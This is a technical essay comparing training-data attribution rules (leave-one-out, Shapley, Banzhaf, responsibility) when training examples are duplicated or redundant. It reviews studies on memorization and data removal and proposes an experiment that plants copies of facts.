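Let v(S) be 1 if S contains at least three of the ten copies, and 0 otherwise. Removing one copy leaves nine, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of 0. Removing all ten takes v from 1 to 0, so the full set has an effect of 1. Removing any eight copies also ends the behaviour, and there are 45 ways to choose eight.

A copy becomes decisive when exactly two of the nine others remain. Reaching that point takes seven deletions, so the copy's degree of responsibility is 1/(7 + 1), or 1/8. Its Shapley value is the share of orders in which it comes third among the copies, which is 1/10. Its Banzhaf value is the share of subsets of the other nine copies that contain exactly two. There are 9 × 8/2 = 36 of these among 512 subsets, so the value is about 0.07.

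If the developer records only whether the model gives the date, run-based credit assigns 1 to whichever copy came third and 0 to the other nine. In the one-weight model, the third copy raises the prediction from 0.75 to 0.875. With a cut-off of 0.8, that copy gets all the credit, although the first copy moved the prediction four times as far.

### A direct route and an indirect one

In the unequal-routes case, the model still gives the date after any single deletion, so all three documents have a leave-one-out effect of 0. Deleting A and B stops it from giving the date, and so does deleting A and C, but deleting B and C doesn't, because A remains. Set-level credit therefore goes to two minimal sets, {A, B} and {A, C}, each with a group effect of 1.

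A becomes decisive once B is deleted, and B and C each become decisive once A is deleted. All three need one other deletion, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

The Banzhaf value for A averages A's contribution over the four subsets of B and C. A adds the date to three of them and nothing to the subset that contains both, so it gets 3/4. B adds the date only to the subset that contains C alone, so it gets 1/4, and so does C.

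For run-based credit and the Shapley value, the six possible orders settle the matter.

| Order of arrival | Document that completes the answer |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, C, B | A |
| B, A, C | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, B, A | B |

Run-based credit reads off one row. The Shapley value uses all six and gives A 4/6, B 1/6 and C 1/6.

The next table combines the results. Its last row is the Shapley value after the similarity discount from Agarwal and colleagues' market design, set so that each identical document elsewhere halves the payment. The calculation assumes that A, B and C are not at all similar to one another.

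| Rule | Threshold: each copy | Threshold: total | A | B | C | Routes: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set-level | no separate share | 1 | no separate share | no separate share | no separate share | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/8 | 1.25 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Shapley | 0.1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.07 | 0.70 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
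| Run-based, order B, C, A | 1 for the third copy, 0 for the rest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley with similarity discount | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

### Equal responsibility for unequal routes

Degree of responsibility is the only rule that gives A, B and C the same positive score. Salimi, Bertossi and colleagues (2016) criticise it for this in *Quantifying Causal Effects on Query Answering in Databases*. Their database example amounts to adding a third route to the museum case, so that the model could infer the date from A alone, from B and C together, or from D, E and F together. Each of the six documents becomes decisive after two deletions, so each has a responsibility of 1/3. Salimi and colleagues think it makes sense for A, the direct route, to get a higher score, and *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) acknowledges that the equal scores may look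 counter-intuitive.

One proposed score is the average effect over random deletions, which equals the Banzhaf value. It gives A 0.656, B and C 0.219 each, and D, E and F 0.094 each. For the same example, Azúa and Bertossi (2025), in *Causality-Based Scores Alignment in Explainable Data Management*, report Shapley values of 0.583 for A, 0.133 each for B and C, and 0.05 each for D, E and F.

The scores are equal because responsibility depends on the smallest number of changes that would make a document decisive, not on how many such minimal sets of changes exist, as *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) points out. Urbaniak and colleagues illustrate a related problem with a dropped match. In one story, the match lands beside a petrol pump. In the other, it lands 200 feet away and sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the pump. A theory that requires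 only that some circumstance reveal the dependence treats the two stories alike, while an average can give less weight to the squirrel.

But the equal scores, unlike the averages, correctly reflect how many deletions are needed. A developer has to break all three routes, which takes three deletions whichever document goes first, so every document scores 1/3.

The averages can also disagree with each other. Azúa and Bertossi construct a database of nine records, which translate into nine museum documents. One document links the museum's opening to the bridge, and two give the bridge's date. Two others link the opening to a church, and four give the church's date. The model needs a link and a date for the same building.

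| Document | Responsibility | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two that date the bridge | 1/4 | 0.074 | 0.060 |
| One of four that date the church | 1/5 | 0.059 | 0.067 |

The Shapley value ranks the church document higher, and the other two rules rank it lower. Very small subsets are more likely to contain a partner for the church document, because two documents link the museum to the church. Subsets with about half the documents usually already contain another document that dates the church. The Shapley value gives the very small subsets more weight than the Banzhaf value does.

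Azúa and Bertossi prove that responsibility and the Banzhaf value never rank two items in opposite orders when an answer needs any one item from each of several groups. The ten articles that depend on a single bridge document fit this pattern.

### Forecasts, shares and histories

In the threshold case, the same copy can score 0, 0.1 or 1. The 0 is the predicted effect of deleting the copy, the 0.1 is its share of the joint effect, and the 1 means it was the third copy to arrive in a particular run. All three numbers can be correct at once, and much of the disagreement between the views is about which one should be called "credit".

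Whether shares must add up to the whole depends on this choice. They must when someone is dividing a fixed sum, but not when they serve as forecasts or as degrees of responsibility, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* notes don't behave like probabilities. A developer who pays by Banzhaf value has to rescale the shares by a factor that differs from case to case, because they total less than 1 in the threshold case and more than 1 in the unequal-routes case. After rescaling in the unequal-routes case, A gets 0.6 and B and C get 0.2 each, so A earns slightly less than under the Shapley value.

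B and C play the same role, and every rule that assigns individual scores treats them alike except run-based credit, which gives C all the credit and B none in the order B, C, A.

Run-based credit and equal shares differ less if nobody recorded the order. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) uses the ten marksmen to distinguish responsibility from blame, and the same distinction applies here. For a developer who can't tell which copy came third, each copy's expected run-based credit is 0.1, which is its Shapley value.

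### Deleting one record

Leave-one-out credit directly measures the effect of deleting one example. Deleting one copy in the threshold case changes nothing, and the same is true of deleting A, B or C alone. A's Shapley value of 2/3 would mislead a developer who took it as the loss to expect from deleting A.

Leave-one-out effects can change after each deletion. Once A is gone, the effects of B and C rise from 0 to 1. In the threshold case, seven sites can withdraw their articles without any effect, and the eighth withdrawal ends the behaviour. A developer who handles deletion requests one at a time therefore has to recompute the effects after each one. The degree of responsibility gives advance warning, since a value of 1/8 means that a copy becomes decisive after seven other deletions.

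*LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment that can check predictions of how omitting a single training example affects a model. It picks 50 examples at random before computing any scores, so the test isn't limited to examples that a method already ranks highly. For each of 50 random seeds, it trains one model on all the data and 50 models that each omit one of the examples, or 2,550 runs in total. Runs with the same seed share starting weights and batches, except that any batch that would have contained the omitted example has seven examples instead of eight. The test compares the predicted ranking of the 50 effects with the measured one.

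Runs on the full and reduced datasets don't have to share seeds. The leave-one-out experiment in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* used independent seeds, but it needed a very large number of runs.

Even the paired design may have too few pairs to measure the effect of deleting a duplicate. Suppose two paired runs typically differ by 0.05 for reasons unrelated to the deleted example. The average over 50 pairs then has a standard error of 0.007, about seven times the effect of removing one of ten copies in the ridge example. Reducing the standard error to half that effect would take about 10,000 pairs.

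### Deleting every source of a behaviour

For this question the developer needs the group effect of a set of documents, and rankings of individual documents can be misleading. In the three-route case, the Shapley and Banzhaf values both rank A, B and C above D, E and F. Deleting the top three documents removes two routes but leaves the third intact, so the model still gives the date. Deleting A, B and D instead would break all three routes.

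In the unequal-routes case, the developer also has to decide whether the goal is to stop the answer, which takes two deletions, or to remove every source, which takes three. Deleting A and B stops the answer but leaves C in the training data, so the date comes back if the developer later adds a document that links the museum to the bridge.

A developer can check whether the deletion worked by retraining without the whole set over several seeds. Heo and colleagues used this kind of retraining on six combinations of dataset and model to test their group scores. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes a related test, which counts how many highly ranked examples a developer must remove before a prediction flips. This count is only an upper limit on the minimum number of removals. With three routes, removing documents in order of Shapley value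 flips the answer at the fourth document, although removing the right three is enough.

### Finding where a fault came from

Suppose 1931 is wrong and the developer wants to find the documents responsible. A ranking that places every source near the top is useful even if its scores are poor forecasts. Leave-one-out credit is the worst choice because it gives A, B and C the same score as an unrelated soup recipe. Responsibility and the two averages give all three a positive score. Run-based credit is useful for questions about training history, such as which batch of data first introduced the error, but in any one run it may give two of the three sources no credit.

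Attribution methods for trained models also miss some of the sources. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on invented facts and measured how many of a fact's N supporting documents appeared in a method's top N. In one task, as N rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 90 per cent to below 10 per cent for TRAK, a gradient-based method, and from 70 to 45 per cent for EK-FAC, a version of influence functions. A developer who used EK-FAC to trace a fault and deleted the top 50 documents would leave about 27 of the sources in place, and the fault would remain if the model could learn the fact from those 27.

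Part of the problem is the factor 1 − p, which shrinks the gradients on the words that state the fact once the model is confident of them. Yu and colleagues divide out this factor and average only the highest-scoring words of each document. With these changes, the share of sources found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. But the corrected scores no longer estimate a leave-one-out effect, so they can be less suitable for predicting what removing a document would do.

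Yu and colleagues also checked the scores on a separate collection of facts by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining. With the largest deletion, accuracy on the facts fell by 40 per cent using the corrected TRAK scores and by 8 per cent using the originals. For EK-FAC, it fell by 46 per cent using the corrected scores and by 30 per cent using the originals.

A developer trimming a loose cluster might add the suspected examples back one at a time. This would identify A but miss B and C, so the developer would also have to test pairs.

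### Paying contributors

The Shapley value suits a market that must pay out the whole sum, treat equal contributions equally, and ignore the order in which the training examples were shuffled. Leave-one-out credit would pay nobody in either case, and run-based credit would pay one contributor, usually chosen by luck.

No rule can give identical data equal credit, distribute the full value and always prevent owners from gaining by copying their data. If A's owner submits it twice in the unequal-routes case, the owner's total Shapley value rises from 2/3 to 5/6, and the values of B and C fall from 1/6 to 1/12 each. If B's owner submits it twice instead, that owner's total stays at 1/6, but C's value rises from 1/6 to 1/4 because C can now be paired with either copy of B.

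Under the Banzhaf value, A's total stays at 3/4 when its owner adds a copy, but in the threshold case a site can gain by copying. One of the ten sites gets 0.070 with one copy, 0.088 with two and 0.081 with three. Han and colleagues' guarantee against gains from copying assumes diminishing returns, but in this case the third copy adds more than the first.

If one person holds both B and C, the Shapley value gives that person a total of 1/3 when the market counts B and C as two contributors and 1/2 when it counts them as one. The Banzhaf value, before any rescaling, gives 1/2 either way.

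Retraining can check the values of v used in the calculation, but it can't show that a tenth is a fair share. A market can test its incentives by resubmitting one contributor's data under a second name and seeing whether that contributor's total rises.

### Thinning out a dataset

A developer who wants a smaller dataset needs to keep something from every group of redundant examples. Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, show why Shapley values, Banzhaf values and leave-one-out credit are misleading guides to what to keep. When any one member of a cluster is enough, each member's Shapley and Banzhaf values shrink as the cluster grows, and leave-one-out credit goes only to examples that are alone in their cluster.

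Suppose eight examples form clusters of three, two, two and one, and all four clusters are worth the same. The developer can delete four examples and still keep one from each cluster. But deleting the examples with the lowest Shapley or Banzhaf values first removes the whole cluster of three, so the third deletion loses that cluster's value. If the test data contain the clusters in the same proportions as the training data, every example has the same Shapley value, and the order of deletion by Shapley value is arbitrary.

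In the unequal-routes case, both averages rank A highest, which is sensible when only one document can stay. Responsibility ranks the three equally, so a developer who broke the tie at random would lose the date two times in three.

Brajovic and colleagues instead estimate how much each training example helps with each test example, then jointly choose which ones to keep. Their objective discourages helping any one test example beyond a set limit. If one copy's help already reaches that limit, a second copy adds nothing, and the method prefers an example from another cluster. They estimate the scores by training models on random 3 per cent subsets. At that rate, each of ten copies would still score about 0.76 in the idealized case, so the copies mask each other only mildly.

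The right limit depends on the behaviour. If a developer keeps only one museum article in the threshold case, the model won't learn the date, because it needs three. Brajovic and colleagues acknowledge that scores for individual examples aren't additive and that their method doesn't explicitly model interactions among several examples.

They tested the method by retraining on the examples it kept and comparing the result with a random selection of the same size. They used six datasets, each cut to 1,000 training examples, and kept between 5 and 30 per cent. Their method gave the best accuracy in 24 of 36 comparisons with its default settings and in 28 after tuning. On the pol dataset, with 5 per cent kept, it reached 75 per cent accuracy, against 67 for random selection and 56 for the Banzhaf value. On nomao, the default settings did worse than random selection over much of the 5 to 30 per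 cent range.

On CIFAR-10, Banzhaf scores estimated from 1,000 models and from 10,000 models both beat random deletion until about half the data had been removed. Beyond that point, the 10,000-model scores did clearly worse than random, while the noisier 1,000-model scores stayed slightly ahead. This fits the cluster analysis, since a more accurate ranking would remove large clusters more reliably.

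## How redundant examples behave in trained models

The worked cases assumed simple rules for what each copy adds. In one, a single copy teaches the model the museum's date completely, and in another each copy closes half of the remaining gap. Only measurements on real networks can show which rule is more accurate and how much copies mask each other in practice.

### Five versions of one answer

*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* reports one of the most direct measurements. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, on 1,500 question-and-answer records, 1,000 of which were unique. The other 500 came from 100 questions that each appeared five times, once with the true answer and four times with one random token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer swapped for another.

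They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the records. A record's self-influence is Feldman and Zhang's memorization score with loss in place of accuracy. It is the average loss on the record among models that did not train on it, minus the average among models that did. To see how much text a model could reproduce, they also gave it each question and compared its answer with the true one using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared runs of words.

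| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU overlap with the true answer | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates appear about a third as important as the unique ones when measured by self-influence, but the model reproduces five times as much of their text.

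A low self-influence can mean either that a record taught the model little or that other records would have taught it the same thing. The ratio in the last row helps to distinguish these cases. For a unique record, no other record has more than about a ninth of its influence. For a record with near-duplicates, the second most influential record has almost as much influence as the first, which suggests that the influence is spread across several records. The ratio would be less useful for large clusters. Ten exact copies would each score about 0.002 in the idealized case at this sampling rate, so the ratio would mostly compare noise.

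A model can get a higher BLEU score without learning the facts. One of the 100 repeated questions asks where the name "Chilean sea bass" comes from. The model reproduced a whole sentence of the true answer, about making the fish attractive to American buyers, but credited the name to a John L. L. Smith in the 1960s instead of Lee Lantz in 1977. A developer who cares about the museum's date would count a similar answer as a failure, no matter how much of the press release it contained.

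### A third instead of a sixteenth

If any one of the five versions lowered the loss as much as all five together, the earlier formula for random subsets, (1 − p)^(k − 1), would give each version 1/16 of the influence it has alone, and self-influence would fall from 1.410 to about 0.088. If the versions didn't substitute for one another at all, self-influence would stay at 1.410. The measured value is 0.495, which is 35 per cent of the value for unique records, so the versions only partly substitute for one another.

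A simple model gives a sense of how much. Suppose each version closes a fraction r of the remaining gap in the loss. Every other version that is present then multiplies what is left for a new version to do by 1 − r, and each is present half the time. On average, a version's self-influence is therefore

(1 − r/2)⁴

times that of a unique record. Full substitution (r = 1) gives 1/16, and r = 0.46 gives the measured 35 per cent. On this model, each version closes a little less than half of the remaining gap. If all five were in the training set, their leave-one-out effects would add up to about a fifth of their joint effect. That is serious masking, though less than in the case where one copy is enough.

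Other curves would fit a single ratio equally well. The altered tokens also complicate the comparison, because the model can learn each version's random token only from that version, and the other versions cannot replace that part of its effect.

Whether a copy is redundant also depends on whether we measure the loss or a right-or-wrong answer. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it. Suppose the first copy of a text raises p from 0.01 to 0.3, the second raises it to 0.6 and the third to 0.8. The loss falls by 3.4, then 0.7, then 0.3. But the model's top choice changes only once, when the correct token becomes more probable than every other token. If this happens with the first copy, the later copies are redundant for the answer but still reduce the loss.

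The researchers could measure how each additional version of a question affects loss without training new models. For each repeated question, about 31 of the 1,000 models should have trained on none of the five versions, 156 on one, 313 on two, 313 on three, 156 on four and 31 on all five. The researchers could then compare the average loss of these groups.

They also trained 1,000 image classifiers on samples from 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and looked for photographs with a low ratio of largest to second-largest influence. In the most extreme case, a photograph had an influence of 0.6680 on its own prediction, and a nearly identical photograph had an influence of 0.6681 on the same prediction. This makes the two interchangeable for that prediction, but it doesn't prove that they mask each other, because two photographs that each contributed a separate half of the effect would also have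 equal influence. Comparing models trained on both, one or neither would distinguish the two possibilities.

### Repetition and regurgitation

Older studies of duplicates mostly measured how often models regurgitate text, or reproduce it word for word. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that regurgitation grows faster than the number of copies, according to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025). Models seldom memorize text that appears only a few times. Also in 2022, Carlini and colleagues found what *Merlin* (2026) describes as a log-linear relationship, in which each doubling of the copies adds about the same amount of regurgitation.

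Leave-one-out credit overstates the copies' joint effect on one of these two curves and understates it on the other. If a behaviour grew with the square of the number of copies, removing one of ten would lose 19 per cent of it, and the ten separate effects would add up to 190 per cent of the joint effect. If it grew with the logarithm of one plus the number of copies, removing one would lose only about 4 per cent, and the ten effects would add up to about 40 per cent, because the copies mask each other.

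The two studies measured different things, which may explain the difference. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often models generate a sequence, while Carlini and colleagues gave models the beginning of a training text and checked whether they continued it exactly.

Deduplication experiments also suggest that one copy of a passage is often not enough for a model to regurgitate it. Lee and colleagues (2022) removed repeated passages from training data, and both *Merlin* and the 2025 survey report that the resulting models produced about a tenth as much memorized text. Deduplication usually leaves one copy in place, so if one copy were enough, removing the others would have made little difference.

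More recent counts show that models can reproduce text that isn't repeated in their training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examines generated passages that match at least 50 tokens of training text. Comma, a language model trained on a collection called the Common Pile, produced 1,767 of these without a prompt. The first 50 tokens appeared only once in the training data for 18 per cent of these passages and at least 100 times for 40 per cent. These shares don't give the risk per copy, because that also depends on how much of the Common Pile appears once and how much appears 100 times.

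The count also depends on the length of the match. In half of the 1,767 cases, the whole passage appeared only once in the training data. At least 32 per cent of the passages therefore had a repeated opening but were unique as a whole. A developer who counts copies of the opening and one who counts copies of the whole passage would disagree about whether these passages are redundant.

### Copies in different words

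Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) studied fuzzy duplicates, which differ slightly from one another. *Merlin* reports their result as fuzzy duplicates contributing about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact duplicates. If that held for the museum, ten slightly altered articles would contribute about as much as eight exact copies. But the rate must depend on how much the copies differ. The five-version experiment altered text with one of Shilov and colleagues' own methods, and it supports their main point because near-duplicates reduced one another's self-influence by about two thirds.

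Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, tested full paraphrases. They wrote three paraphrases of each of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They then fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, on about 100,000 other training examples mixed with one, two or three paraphrases of each question, with or without an exact copy. Accuracy on these questions rose as they added paraphrases, so the later paraphrases still helped after the first, and it rose further with the exact copy.

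The experiment can't show how much each paraphrase contributed, because Kirchenbauer and colleagues added them in order of similarity to the original question, starting with the least similar. The gain from a second or third paraphrase could come from having more paraphrases or from having a closer one.

They also estimated how densely a model's training data cover the area around each test text. For the pretraining data of another language model, Pythia-6.9B, the result depended on how they estimated density. Texts with many close neighbours were slightly easier for the model to predict, but texts that scored as dense against a random sample of the training data were harder to predict.

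Yu and colleagues have since varied the number of differently worded documents much more widely, using a model with 4 billion weights. The planted documents were the only source of the invented facts. One task taught functions that always return the same value, and the other taught rules for sending objects to one of two queues based on a single property. The test questions used wording that appeared in none of the documents.

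| Documents per fact | Passes over each document | Accuracy on functions | Accuracy on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 88.5% | 55.2% |
| 5 | 40 | 100% | 75.8% |
| 10 | 20 | 100% | 87.6% |
| 30 | 7 | 100% | 90.2% |
| 50 | 4 | 100% | 95.8% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent on the rules. Yu and colleagues kept the length of training about the same in every row, so the model saw documents about each fact roughly 200 times whether it had one document or fifty. The table therefore shows the benefit of variety. For the functions, five documents worked as well as fifty. For the rules, one document repeated 200 times taught the model almost nothing it could apply to a new question, while fifty documents seen four times each brought it close to perfect, even though all the documents about a rule contain the same eight worked cases and differ only in details such as the title, the order of the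 cases and the wording of the rule.

For the rules, accuracy rose by 5.6 points between 30 and 50 documents. That is about 0.3 points per document, compared with an average of 0.9 over all fifty, so the documents seem partly redundant by that stage. But the results for 30 documents varied by about 5 points between random seeds. Runs with fewer documents also made more passes over them, so deleting one document from a fixed training schedule might have a different effect.

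### Layers of exposed records

Removing some training examples can also change how important the others look. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues described a "privacy onion effect" in image classifiers. They removed the images that an attacker could most easily identify as training data, and some images that had previously seemed safe became easy to identify.

Masking is a possible explanation, but probably not masking between exact copies. Exact copies mask one another equally, so none of them would be among the most exposed images, which the researchers removed first. More likely, an unusual photograph also supplies most of what the model would learn from a plainer one. Removing the unusual photograph would then make the plainer one the model's main source of that information.

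Sindlinger and colleagues found a different effect of removing examples. After they removed sentences about certain facts from the training data, their model correctly answered some unrelated questions that the original model had got wrong. They think that removing "Warsaw", for example, stops it from competing with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. An attribution method that assumes each fact has separate sources would miss both effects.

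### Removing every known source

Sindlinger and colleagues mainly wanted to check whether influence functions find the right training data, which requires knowing where a behaviour came from. They trained small language models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that should have taught a particular fact or grammatical pattern.

Removing training examples often reduced accuracy on grammar. The largest model's accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, fell from 86 to 54 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The tests of factual knowledge used only facts whose two entities, such as Paris and France, appeared together at least ten times in the training data. Removing every sentence that contained both entities, along with sentences containing just one of them if that entity was rare enough, lowered accuracy by only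 3.7 points from 18.8 per cent on one corpus and by 3.2 points from 20.5 per cent on Wikipedia.

These small drops are the net result of larger losses and gains. On Wikipedia, the original model recalled about 660 of the 3,221 facts. The retrained model lost 261 of them, or 40 per cent, but it must have gained about 158 others, since the net loss was about 103. Some of this change is probably noise, because Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model once and shuffled the two training sets separately. The retrained model still recalled about 60 per cent of the facts that the original model had recalled, even though every source the filter could find had been removed. The filter may have missed sentences that used other names for the entities, and the model may have inferred some facts from related ones.

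The main results don't compare facts that had ten supporting sentences with facts that had hundreds, and the experiment didn't remove the sentences one at a time. It therefore measures group effects but can't show how much each sentence in a group contributes.

Sindlinger and colleagues then tested influence functions only on facts that the original model had learned and the retrained model had not. This is sensible for checking an attribution method against a known source, but it excludes facts that the retrained model still learned from other sources. The test is therefore most likely to miss the hardest cases of redundancy.

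### The same fact several times in one input

Masking also occurs when a model answers questions about a document it reads. Researchers can hide part of the document and ask again without retraining the model. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure how often removing a single source gives the wrong impression.

Long documents often repeat a fact, for example in a chart, in the text beside it and again in a summary. In a sample of questions from one standard benchmark, 19.5 per cent had another copy of a required fact outside the location the benchmark treats as the source. For financial reports, the share was about half.

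They then gave four models six-page excerpts in which the fact appeared more than once, and hid either the benchmark's location or every copy they had found. The table includes only questions that each model answered correctly with nothing hidden.

| Model | Questions | Still correct with the benchmark's location hidden | Still correct with every copy hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
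| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

For 41 to 56 per cent of these questions, depending on the model, hiding one location left the answer correct but hiding every copy made it wrong. Hiding random parts of the same total size changed the answer in at most about 10 per cent of cases. The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues chose inputs that contained a copy. They also tested comparison questions with no known copies. For two of the models, more of those answers stayed correct after hiding than the researchers had allowed, often because the fact was still visible elsewhere.

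They also tested a method similar to a datamodel, which hides random blocks of text and fits a linear model to the changes in the answer. When the fact had copies, the benchmark's location received about a third of the score it received otherwise. All the copies together received about as much as a single source did without copies. Averaging over random removals therefore split a roughly constant total among the copies, much as Shapley values do.

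Yuan and colleagues point out that none of these tests can show which copy the model used. If two passages both state the fact, hiding one, the other or both gives the same results whichever one the model used. Retraining has the same limit, so a developer who wants to know which museum article the model learned the date from needs a record of the training run.

### An experiment with planted copies

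The studies so far measure different parts of the problem. A more decisive experiment would plant invented facts in the training data with a known number of copies, then remove one, some or all of the copies and retrain.

Two projects already control the number of copies during pretraining. *Hubble* (2025) inserts texts into a large web corpus up to 256 times each, after removing 7,540 documents that already matched them. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) divides book excerpts into 12 groups of 2,810 and repeats them between 1 and 128 times, depending on the group. It balances the groups by how predictable the excerpts are to a model that hasn't trained on them, so differences between groups should mostly reflect the number of copies. Both designs can show how a behaviour grows with exact repetition. The experiment proposed here would add other kinds of copy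 and remove copies of the same fact.

It would need three kinds of copy, each for a separate set of facts:

- exact copies of one article that gives the year a museum opened;
- articles that give the year in different words;
- pairs of documents that give it only in combination, as in the bridge example.

If a fact has ten exact copies, removing different numbers of them would distinguish the idealized rules. The table shows how far the behaviour would fall under each rule.

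| How the behaviour depends on the copies | Remove 1 | Remove 5 | Remove 9 | Remove 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Five copies are enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each copy closes half the remaining gap | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| Each copy adds a tenth | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| All ten copies are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No single column separates all five rules, so the experiment has to include removals of several sizes. It should record both the probability the model gives the correct year and whether its answer is right, because copies can be redundant for one but not the other.

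Retraining once for every removal would take a lot of compute. *LoRIF* used 2,550 runs to cover only 50 examples, with a small model and 1,024 training sequences. Planting many facts in each model would let each run test many removals. With 50 facts for each combination of the three kinds of copy and four cluster sizes (4, 10, 30 and 100), each model would contain 600 planted facts. In each run, every fact would be randomly assigned to lose none, one, half, all but one or all of its copies. Fifty runs would then give 500 measurements for each combination of kind, cluster size and removal.

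If the probability of the correct year typically varies by 0.05 between runs for unrelated reasons, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.003. This is precise enough to distinguish a drop of 0.1 from a drop of 0.001 when one of ten copies is removed, but not to distinguish a drop of 0.001 from no drop.

Experimenters should replace each removed document with an unrelated one of the same length, so that the other documents keep their places in training. They should also keep every copy of some planted facts in all runs. If the model's answers about those facts change when other facts lose copies, the facts are interfering with one another, as the facts about Warsaw and Prague apparently did.

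Researchers should vary the order of the documents between runs and record each order. They could then check whether removing an early copy has a different effect from removing a late one. The 2025 survey describes the effect of duplicate timing as unclear. The same records would also let researchers compare run-based credit with the measured effects of removal.

For the pairs of documents, the researchers should remove the document that links the museum to the bridge in one run and the document that dates the bridge in another. Some models may never learn to combine the two, in which case removing either document will have no effect, and a developer could mistake this for redundancy. The researchers should therefore check that the model gives the right year when both documents are present and no article states the year directly.

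Fifty pretraining runs of a large model would cost too much, so the full design suits fine-tuning or small models. At larger scales, researchers could give some facts nine copies and others ten in a single run, then compare the two groups. But some facts are easier to learn than others. If the probability of the correct year has a standard deviation of 0.3 across facts, the difference between two groups of 1,000 facts would have a standard error of about 0.013. Researchers could then tell whether the tenth copy still adds a tenth of the behaviour, but they could not detect the much smaller effects expected under masking.
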